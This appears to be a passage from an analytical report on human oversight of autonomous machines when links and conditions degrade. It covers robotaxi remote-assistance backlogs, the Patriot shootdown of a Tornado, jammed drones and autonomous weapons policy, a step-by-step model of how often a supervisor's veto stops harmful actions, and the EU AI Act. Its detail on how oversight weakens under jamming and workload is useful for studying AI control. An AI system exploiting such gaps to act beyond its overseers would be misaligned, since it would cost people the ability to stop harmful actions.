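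If a blackout leads 800 of the cars to send one extra request every 20 minutes, the total rises by 40 requests a minute to 65, but the agents can answer only 40. After ten minutes, more than 200 requests are waiting and a new one takes about five minutes to reach an agent, even though waiting cars send no new requests. If the agents answer requests in order of arrival, cars in cities with power wait just as long.

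If requests arrived independently, 65 in one minute would be practically impossible, since that is eight standard deviations above the average. Years of ordinary data could therefore make the staffing look generous. The blackout may also slow the agents, because dark intersections are harder to judge. Stalled cars can then block others, which also request help.

Stopping each car safely doesn't solve this problem, because many stopped cars can block a street. To keep up, the company in this example would need over 60% more agents at short notice, or far fewer requests. Zoox says it monitors how busy its agents are and will add staff or take taxis out of service when necessary. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble, but it waited almost an hour after requests surged. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi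 readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, who also worked on the fan-out studies, called for federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

### What Waymo changed

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there would have more context and send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March, the company reported better staffing for major incidents, more training for hotline staff and a system for ranking problems by urgency. But it declined to say when it would have more capacity, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA). Since July 2026, state law has required companies to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

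Marking a blackout region is the most promising of these changes because, unlike adding agents, it removes requests that share a cause. However, it leaves more decisions to the car. During the December blackout, police directed traffic at some intersections. In November 2026, Waymo issued a recall because its cars could fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car had stopped for an officer in May, lost sight of them behind passing traffic, driven on and hit another vehicle. Waymo has since updated the software, but the crash shows how a car can make a mistake at a dark intersection if it decides without asking.

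Later emergencies have only partly tested the changes. KQED reports that a Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, in March. Holiday gridlock disabled some of the company's cars in July (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*). In November, several stalled on flooded streets in San Francisco (Slashdot, 2026, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*). Cars clearly still get in the way during emergencies, but these cases are weak evidence about whether Waymo could now prevent a backlog, because gridlock or deep water can stop a car however quickly an agent answers.

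California's regulator asked Waymo in May for its procedures during major disruptions and approved an expansion of its service in August. Huneycutt (2026) notes in the approval letter, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, that San Diego's transit agency had objected, citing the blackout. The regulator's staff ruled that such objections were outside the scope of their review.

### A wrong answer in Austin

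A prompt answer can also be wrong. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes a case from January 12, 2026, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A school bus in Austin had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

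A driverless taxi sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and there were no crashes.

The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't attribute the error to workload, latency or any other cause. Markey's office asks whether the agent had a US driver's license and whether the video was out of date. The license question mainly concerns Waymo's agents abroad. A normal delay of a fraction of a second would hardly explain the agent's answer, since the bus was standing still with its signals on. The agent may have misread an unclear picture, answered in a hurry, or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the signals were off. No evidence published so far favors one of these explanations.

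The case exposes a weakness in the companies' assurance that their cars can reject bad advice. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data and reject one that would hit a cyclist. Rejecting a wrong answer to a factual question is harder, because the car requests help when it can't reliably determine the fact itself.

How much an answer should count depends on how sure the car was beforehand. Suppose agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. If the car thinks there is a 50% chance that the signals are active, a "No" lowers it to 2%. If the car starts at 90%, the chance after a "No" is

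0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = about 16%

That is far too high to drive past children boarding a bus. A car in this position should stay where it is and send the question to a second agent, which would take only a few more seconds.

Waymo had recalled its software over school buses in December 2025, before this incident. The NTSB has since added a case from March 25 to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. When the investigation opened in January 2026, the agency expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months, according to Engadget's *NTSB will investigate why Waymo's robotaxis are illegally passing school buses*.

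## Human approval of weapons when links fail

On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait as it returned from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based air defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks, and it had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, whereas a driverless taxi can usually stop and wait for an operator's answer.

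### What the Patriot crew knew

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of a British board of inquiry. The crew of a missile battery were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The battery sent an automatic identification friend or foe (IFF) radio query, which friendly aircraft answer with a code. It received no reply, and the crew fired in self-defence.

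| What the crew had | What lay behind it |
|---|---|
| A symbol for an anti-radiation missile | The Tornado had begun its descent to base, and its flight path met very broad criteria based on missiles from around the world |
| No reply to the encrypted IFF query | The jet's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not show |
| No second, unencrypted IFF check | The battery did not have the codes loaded, perhaps because of its poor contact with headquarters |
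| No wide picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery |

The software used the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the symbol already reflected the missing reply. To the crew, the missing reply probably seemed to confirm the symbol, but they had less independent evidence than they seemed to have.

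The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the jet when its flight path changed. The crew could not have known this, and if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed them.

### Crew error and system design

The board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the routes assigned to returning aircraft and the battery's isolation. It found that the crew had followed their rules. The closest the crew came to a mistake was firing early, but the army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If automation bias played a part, the training had encouraged it. Crews had also practised against generic threats rather than Iraqi ones, and their training had not focused on recognizing false alarms. Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament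 that there was no single cause.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed how Patriot performed throughout the campaign. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But Patriot missiles also hit two friendly aircraft, killing three people, and the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that they mistook for an enemy one.

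The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack. But in this war, the nine missiles came amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so almost a third of its alerts would have been false. This assumes that the software classified each flight only once, but with about 60 batteries deployed, the Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. Neither report mentions a real attack by an anti-radiation missile, so the symbol for that threat may have deserved even less trust than the others.

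The Defense Science Board called for more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. More control alone might not have saved the Tornado, because a crew who saw the same symbol, got no IFF reply and had no better link to headquarters could easily have made the same decision by hand. The British board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognize the jet as friendly. But a good link isn't enough either, since the Uruzgan airstrike went wrong with far more information available.

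Neither published summary reports the crew's workload or how much of this engagement the software handled. The case is therefore much better evidence about design and training than about how a minute of pressure affects judgment.

### How jamming moves the decision in Ukraine

In Ukraine, the vulnerable link is often between the pilot and the weapon. Many attack drones used there in 2025 and 2026 depend on a pilot who watches live video and steers by radio. Jamming can degrade the video, block the commands, or both, and is often worst close to the target.

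Jamming can save a target when the drone needs its pilot until impact, but losing the link matters much less when onboard software can complete the approach. As jamming improves, both armies therefore have more reason to hand that stage over to software. Some drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control without a radio link but limits how far and how freely they can fly.

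Onboard guidance can involve human judgment in two very different ways. In the first, the pilot selects a vehicle while the link still works, and the software then follows that vehicle. In the second, a person sends the drone to an area, and the software searches for a target that fits a description. A person makes a decision in both cases, but in the second that person never sees the vehicle the drone attacks.

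How often the second arrangement occurs is uncertain. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that weapons with autonomous functions have raised concern in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and that the degree of human oversight varies. In CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, activists claim that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few instances but not widely deployed. These claims are hard to check, because a video of a strike doesn't show whether a pilot or the software chose the target. Manufacturers and armies also have reasons to exaggerate what their drones can do.

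An opinion article in War on the Rocks argues that talk of a human "in the loop" misleads people, because even conventional weapons don't have continuous oversight, and that the emphasis should be on human judgment before a weapon is deployed. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, but it goes roughly where someone aimed it, whereas a drone that searches for targets selects one only after the person has finished deciding.

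### Three kinds of approval

Suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy unit from bringing up ammunition and tanks. The commander could approve an attack in three ways.

| Decision | What the commander can know | What may change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A specific truck, just before the attack | Which truck it is and who is near it, as far as the picture shows | Whatever happens in the last few seconds |
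| A specific truck, before contact is lost | The same, but at an earlier time | The truck may move or unload, civilians may approach, soldiers may surrender, and the drone may confuse it with another truck |
| An area and a type of target | What is usually in the area and how well the software has done in tests | Which vehicles and people are there, and whether they resemble those in the tests |

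Approval over a delayed link and approval before the link breaks differ mainly in the age of the evidence. With half a second of latency each way and two seconds to decide, the commander's evidence is three seconds old when the command reaches the drone. If contact breaks two minutes before impact, the evidence is at least two minutes old when the drone hits. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers about four metres in three seconds, but 168 metres in two minutes, which is far enough to reach the truck from outside the picture.

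An early approval can rest on better judgment than a late one, but on older evidence. Early on, the commander may have time to study the target, consult a lawyer and find out whether other troops know something about it. In the last seconds, the commander may have a poor picture and no time to ask anyone about it. Early approval suits a bunker much better than a truck because a bunker can't drive away, though people can still walk into it after the approval.

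A commander who approves an area and a target type accepts an error rate without judging any particular target, and that rate depends on what else is in the area. Suppose there are ten enemy tanks and 200 other vehicles, and the software recognizes 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for tanks. On average it selects 9.5 tanks and two other vehicles, so about 17% of the vehicles it selects are not tanks.

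If nine of the tanks leave after the commander has given approval, the averages become 0.95 tanks and two other vehicles, and 68% of the choices are wrong. The software performs as it did in testing, but the approval no longer makes sense. With the link down, the commander can't learn that the tanks have gone or call off the search. An approval that expires after ten minutes is less risky than one that lasts a day, because less can change in ten minutes.

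### The case for onboard autonomy

Crew safety is one reason to let a weapon continue alone. To stay in radio contact, pilots must remain within range, and their transmissions can give away their position. If the drone can finish without them, they can move or stop transmitting sooner.

Fast attacks can also leave too little time for human approval. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and a person needs 12 seconds to assess each, that person can assess only five, and a system that waits for consent would let the other 15 through. Patriot's record against ballistic missiles in 2003 shows how valuable fast automation can be, although the report doesn't establish how many of those missiles the crews could have stopped with a slower procedure.

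Supporters also point to wars in which links are likely to fail altogether. The article in War on the Rocks describes autonomous weapons as increasingly critical for the US military as it prepares for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. If a weapon always aborted its attack when it lost contact, an enemy could stop it by jamming the link.

### The case against it

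Opponents of autonomous weapons object mainly to losing human control over force. Human Rights Watch (2023), which co-founded the campaign Stop Killer Robots, wants a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and on all autonomous weapons that target people. It cites ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns. Responsibility is hard to assign when a commander approved an area for attack, a company wrote the software and no person selected the vehicle that the weapon destroyed.

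Operators also can't call off a weapon that is out of contact, even if an analyst spots a child near the target ten seconds after the link fails. And a software error can affect many weapons at once. A tired pilot who misreads a picture makes one error, but a hundred drones with the same software may all misread the same kind of vehicle, much as one blackout affected hundreds of driverless taxis.

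These arguments are stronger for some of the three kinds of approval than for others. Most of the gain in crew safety comes from letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a person has already chosen. Defence against a salvo may require software to choose among incoming objects, because there is often no time for a person to do so. These objects are mostly missiles and drones with nobody on board, but the Tornado incident shows that even a purely defensive system can kill people its designers never meant it to hit. Neither crew safety nor lack of time does much to justify sending weapons to search a populated area for vehicles or people. The case for that depends on the military value of attacking more targets with fewer people, and on test results that still hold when the weapon arrives.

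### What the US directive requires

The US Department of Defense sets American policy on such weapons in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the latest publicly known version of the directive. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and it does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon outright.

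The directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The commander's first two options would therefore normally count as semi-autonomous, even if the drone flies the last two minutes alone. The third is autonomous and generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

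The rules on lost communications have changed. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the previous version, dealt with semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. If communications degraded or failed, such a weapon was not to select and attack targets that an authorized person had not already chosen. The 2023 policy no longer contains this sentence, but several of its provisions cover some of the same ground:

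- A weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode, so it no longer qualifies as semi-autonomous.
- A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must stop or obtain further input from an operator. Without a link, it can only stop.
- Designers must minimize the probability and consequences of failures, and the directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failure.

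The change may be small in practice, since the 2012 version also let senior officials approve autonomous weapons outside its standard categories, but an explicit design rule was easier to test than general requirements.

Some defensive weapons that choose their own targets are exempt from the senior review, provided that they are used to stop sudden or massed attacks, the targets are objects rather than people, and an operator can intervene. The 2012 exemption covered the defence of crewed installations and platforms. The 2023 version adds networked defence from a different location and the defence of uncrewed vehicles. In those cases the operator may be far away, so the ability to intervene may depend on a link that an enemy can jam.

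Human Rights Watch objects that the directive does not define an "appropriate" level of judgment or specify who decides it. The group also criticizes the removal of several references to "control". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment, and that the requirement for human judgment remained.

The text may soon change, if it hasn't already. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, apparently without a public announcement of a new version. The memorandum requires military AI to have controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Nobody can do either while a weapon is out of contact, so the update will need to explain how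 the requirement applies to such weapons.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, an opinion piece from a Washington think tank, argues that the software linking sensors, target choices and weapons should count as a weapon system in its own right. Under the 2023 definitions, a weapon whose software finds and prioritizes targets counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which ones to attack. It would formally meet that definition even if the operator approved the software's list without reading it.

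American targeting doctrine already anticipates a smaller human role. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a revision approved in April 2026 foresees systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. It adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That response describes current practice, so it can be consistent with the doctrine's forecast.

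Monitoring after deployment is another weak point. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office asked officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and officials for three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. But a commander who approves an area relies on the software's error rate, and without monitoring nobody will notice if that rate gets worse.

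### The UN decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, states meeting in Geneva agreed to extend their long-running talks on autonomous weapons by two years and to work towards possible international rules by 2028, CNA reports. They left open whether any rules would be legally binding. The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Decisions under the treaty require consensus, so a single country can block a proposal.

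Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. Human Rights Watch had counted more than 70 countries in favour of a new treaty in 2023. Ukraine was among the states that supported or would have accepted a binding protocol, according to *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Ukraine took this position despite having a pressing military reason to want drones that can withstand jamming.

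The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules and argues that people must keep control over decisions to use force. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but acknowledged that it fell short of what Secretary-General António Guterres had sought. Stop Killer Robots called the outcome watered down.

The negotiators now have to decide what counts as human control. If approving an area and a target type is enough, a treaty could allow weapons to search for targets long after contact is lost. A treaty that required a person to choose each target would rule out many defences against massed missile attacks, unless it exempted them as the US directive does.

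## How much protection a human decision gives

Treaties, laws and company rules can require that a person approve a machine's actions or be able to stop them. The protection this gives depends on how many harmful actions the person would stop, and that number can fall sharply when communication links and working conditions are poor.

### Four steps to a veto

Under management by exception, a harmful action goes ahead unless the supervisor completes a chain of steps:

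chance of stopping it = link works × she notices in time × she judges correctly × veto arrives in time

The table follows 100 harmful actions through the chain. The percentages are illustrative, not measurements.

| Step | Good conditions | Still stoppable | Poor conditions | Still stoppable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice reaches her | 99% | 99 | 80% | 80 |
| She notices it in time | 95% | 94 | 70% | 56 |
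| She judges it correctly | 95% | 89 | 75% | 42 |
| Veto arrives in time | 99% | 88 | 85% | 36 |

The supervisor stops 88% of harmful actions in good conditions. In poor conditions she stops 36%, even though no single step fails more than 30% of the time.

Multiplying the values is correct only if each one is conditional on the steps before it. The 75% applies to the notices she has seen in time, not to all 100. Measuring each step separately can easily give the wrong answer. If a jammer blocks both directions for a fifth of the shift, 80% of notices and 80% of vetoes get through overall. But when a notice has just arrived, the link was working a moment ago, so the veto's chance is better than 80%. Multiplying 0.80 × 0.80 would count the same outage twice and understate the protection. Taking her accuracy from a test in which she had plenty of time would overstate it, because in practice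 she has only the time left after she notices the alert.

Repairing one step leaves the losses at the other steps. Even with a perfect link in both directions, the supervisor in poor conditions would stop only 0.70 × 0.75 = 53% of harmful actions. The actual gain might be larger, since a clearer, more current picture should also improve her judgment.

The machine's own error rate matters at least as much. Suppose it attempts 1,000 actions and ten are harmful. About one gets past the supervisor in good conditions and about six in poor ones. A machine that attempted only one harmful action in 1,000 would do about as well unsupervised as the first machine does with a supervisor in good conditions. This is a reason to spend money on the machine first, provided that its makers have tested it in the conditions it will meet.

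### When silence blocks the action

Under management by consent, a lost message or an unnoticed alert blocks the action. Suppose the link again delivers 80% of requests, and the supervisor answers every one that arrives but approves 25% of the harmful ones. The system then carries out 20% of harmful actions (0.80 × 0.25), compared with 64% under management by exception.

| Fate of 100 harmful actions, poor conditions | Exception | Consent |
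|---|---|---|
| Message never reaches her | 20 go ahead | 20 blocked |
| She doesn't notice it in time | 24 go ahead | None, because she answers everything |
| She misjudges it | 14 go ahead | 20 go ahead |
| Her veto arrives too late | 6 go ahead | Does not arise |
| Total that go ahead | 64 | 20 |

The supervisor makes more misjudgments under consent only because she judges 80 cases instead of 56. If she answered only 70% of the requests that arrived, 14 harmful actions would go ahead instead of 20, so leaving requests unanswered would make the system safer in this respect.

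Under consent, a lost request blocks a useful action just as it blocks a harmful one. Of the 1,000 actions, 990 are useful, and a link that loses a fifth of the requests blocks 198 of them, even if the supervisor never refuses one by mistake. She stops about 4.4 more of the ten harmful actions than she would under exception, so about 45 useful actions are blocked for each extra harmful one stopped.

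Whether requiring consent is worth the blocked actions depends on what those actions are. A search drone that can hover and send its request again loses a few minutes. A weapon that holds its fire against a truck misses an opportunity, while a wrong attack kills people, so consent is easy to justify even at 45 to one. Against incoming missiles, a blocked action may mean a missed interception, and requiring consent could then cause more deaths than it prevents.

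Consent also takes far more of the supervisor's time. The 800 requests that reach her would take two hours and 40 minutes at 12 seconds each. Only eight of them are harmful, so she could approve all of them unread and be right 99% of the time.

Pressure to keep up weakens this protection. Every unanswered request leaves a machine idle, which managers and customers see at once, whereas a wrong approval is rare and may go unnoticed. Ben Green, a University of Michigan professor who studies government algorithms, made a similar point in the *Financial Times*. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes him on overseers who have many cases to review on a tight schedule. In the puzzle experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, a countdown made people copy more of the AI's poor recommendations.

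If haste raises the supervisor's rate of wrong approvals from 25% to 50%, the share of harmful actions that get through doubles to 40%. At a rate of about 80%, management by consent lets through as many harmful actions as management by exception did, and it still blocks a fifth of the useful ones.

### The argument that oversight is nominal

Oversight is nominal when a person formally decides but has little real chance of changing the outcome. Critics argue that this can be worse than having no overseer at all. Laid out step by step, the argument is:

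1. Lawmakers, companies or armies accept a risky machine because a person can stop it.
2. That person often lacks the time, information, attention or working link to catch its mistakes.
3. The person therefore stops far fewer harmful actions than they assumed.
4. Had they known this, they would have improved the machine, restricted it or rejected it.
5. When it does harm, the blame falls on the person who could in theory have stopped it.
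6. So a human decision can leave the public less safe and shield those who chose the machine.

Much of the argument that human review gives false assurance comes from Green (2021), who surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are largely unable to do the checking these policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability for harm. In the earlier calculation, a regulator who assumes good conditions would expect 12 of every 100 harmful actions to get through, but in poor conditions 64 would.

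The weakest premise is the claim about what decision-makers would otherwise have done, because nobody can observe it. If a company would have deployed the machine anyway, a supervisor who stops 36% of harmful actions is much better than none. But the public may be worse off with her than without her if the regulator allowed the machine only because she would supervise it.

The premise about blame comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator can likewise absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator.

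One of Elish's two main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the backup pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident.

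Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that attention settled on them rather than on the people who had designed the control room and put off repairs. Green describes a similar shift of blame to frontline staff after a wrongful arrest in Detroit. A few chosen cases can't show how often this happens, and it isn't inevitable. The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had followed their rules, and it looked well beyond the crew for causes.

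### Three replies

Defenders of human oversight reply that people catch errors that machines share. If a hundred drones run the same software, checking one drone's identification against another's adds little. A person may recognize something the software never learned, or know from the radio that a road has reopened. Green himself reports a case in which staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

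How much protection this reply gives depends on how independent the person's judgment is. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), which is about research rather than supervision, warns that human and machine judgments may be correlated because both rely on the same data or conventional assumptions. A supervisor has a more basic problem, since she often sees the scene only through the machine's camera. In the earlier example, the machine was wrong in 5% of cases, and a supervisor who judged independently let errors through in 1% of cases. If the blurred picture that misled the machine makes her misjudge 60% of its errors, she lets errors through in 3% of cases.

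Another reply is that accountability is valuable in itself. Someone who may lose her liberty or her life has a claim to have another person consider her particular case and answer for the decision, even if software would make fewer mistakes on average. Green discusses such arguments about dignity and individual justice. They strongly support real consideration, but they don't justify having a supervisor who approves 800 requests in a shift without reading them. The supervisor's name on the decision identifies someone to blame, which Elish objects to.

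Accountability can also rest with the institution. Green proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through democratic procedures, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

Finally, defenders can accept that overseers often fail and conclude that they need better conditions. In the calculation, better conditions raise the share of harmful actions stopped from 36% to 88% without removing anyone from the decision. I find no answer to this reply where the employer controls the conditions, such as staffing and screen design. The reply is much weaker where an enemy jams the link or the machine must act within seconds.

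### Do people and machines do better together?

Experiments that compare people, machines and human-machine pairs partly test both the argument and the replies. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, pairs did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the machine did better alone (g = −0.23).

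The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, pairs beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, pairs did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Two tasks from one set of experiments, with the same interface and equally accurate AI, show the contrast:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
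| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. If they are right, supervisors are least likely to improve the average result when the machine handles routine cases better than they do, as it often does.

A person could lower average accuracy and still prevent serious harm. The person and AI together got four fewer hotel reviews in 100 right than the AI alone. That could happen if people corrected six of the AI's 27 errors and spoiled ten of its 73 correct answers. If the corrected errors were attacks on civilians and the spoiled answers were needless stops, the trade would be well worth making. The meta-analysis counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it can't show whether a person with a veto prevents serious harm.

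*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) later covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

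Results in medicine are similar. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians working with a language model did not always outperform the model alone. Too little trust in the model can be the cause. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a trial with 227 radiologists in which an AI model was more accurate than most of them. The radiologists did not improve on average with its help because they gave its output too little weight.

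Some evidence also suggests that human–AI pairs perform better when people receive feedback. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the first meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. With this feedback, pairs tended to beat the better of the human or AI alone (g = 0.12), and without it they tended to fall short (g = −0.17), but neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI also explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without).

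No experiment in the set varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. Supervisors would also rarely get this kind of feedback after a veto.

Dividing the work may help more than having a person check everything. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI pairs did better when each handled different parts of a task, though this too is only a correlation. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) argues that people who are less accurate than a machine might still improve the joint result. One condition is that their confidence matches their accuracy, so that their answers count for less when they are uncertain.

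These experiments mostly concern separate cases such as images, reviews and medical questions. They provide little evidence about someone supervising several vehicles over a failing link, who would probably add less than the participants did. On balance, they undermine the assumption that adding a person always makes a machine safer, but not the case for adding a person who has information the machine lacks.

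### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
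- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a way that brings it to a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers allowed exceptions for some police, migration and border uses.

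The list covers much of what a supervisor needs, but Article 14 sets no minimum time for a decision, no maximum number of systems per person and no share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could supply a stop button that works perfectly in a test but rarely helps in practice, though Article 14 may require more, depending on how standards and courts interpret the word "effectively". A remote stop button also needs a working link. Awareness of automation bias is a modest safeguard too, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent it.

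Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Lawmakers postponed the rules in July 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), high-risk systems on the market by the relevant date generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

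Even then, Article 14 will not directly cover many machines that people supervise remotely. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows that most of the Act's high-risk requirements don't apply directly to AI in motor vehicles, unmanned aircraft or, since the amendment, machinery. Separate EU laws govern those products. Annex III does cover AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic.

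The Act also excludes AI systems that companies or governments supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The reason, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, is that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. That leaves human control of autonomous weapons to existing international law, national policy and the talks in Geneva.

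## Ways to protect the supervisor's judgment

A supervisor can stop a harmful action only if the link works, she notices the problem, she judges it correctly and her veto arrives in time. Most protective measures help with one or two of these requirements, and most also introduce a new way to fail.

### Giving the supervisor fewer decisions

A preset tactic is a ready-made order for a whole group of robots, such as "search this building". The supervisor gives one order instead of ten, which frees time for noticing and judging. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a military interface in which the operator picks a tactic and the software assigns and coordinates the robots. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, reports that group-level control can keep workload constant as a swarm grows, while workload rises sharply under manual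 control. But one mistaken order misdirects the whole group, and some situations fit no preset. The commanders in the OFFSET exercise lost the benefit whenever they had to select robots one by one.

A cap on vehicles per person protects the same two steps, but it should depend on the link. In the fan-out example, seven drones that each needed 30 seconds of help after 300 seconds alone kept a supervisor busy 64% of the time. If a slow link lengthens each interaction to 50 seconds, five drones keep her busy 71% of the time and four keep her busy 57%. Under the 70% rule of thumb, the cap then falls from seven to four. Someone else has to take over the other three drones while the slow link makes it hardest to explain what those drones are doing.

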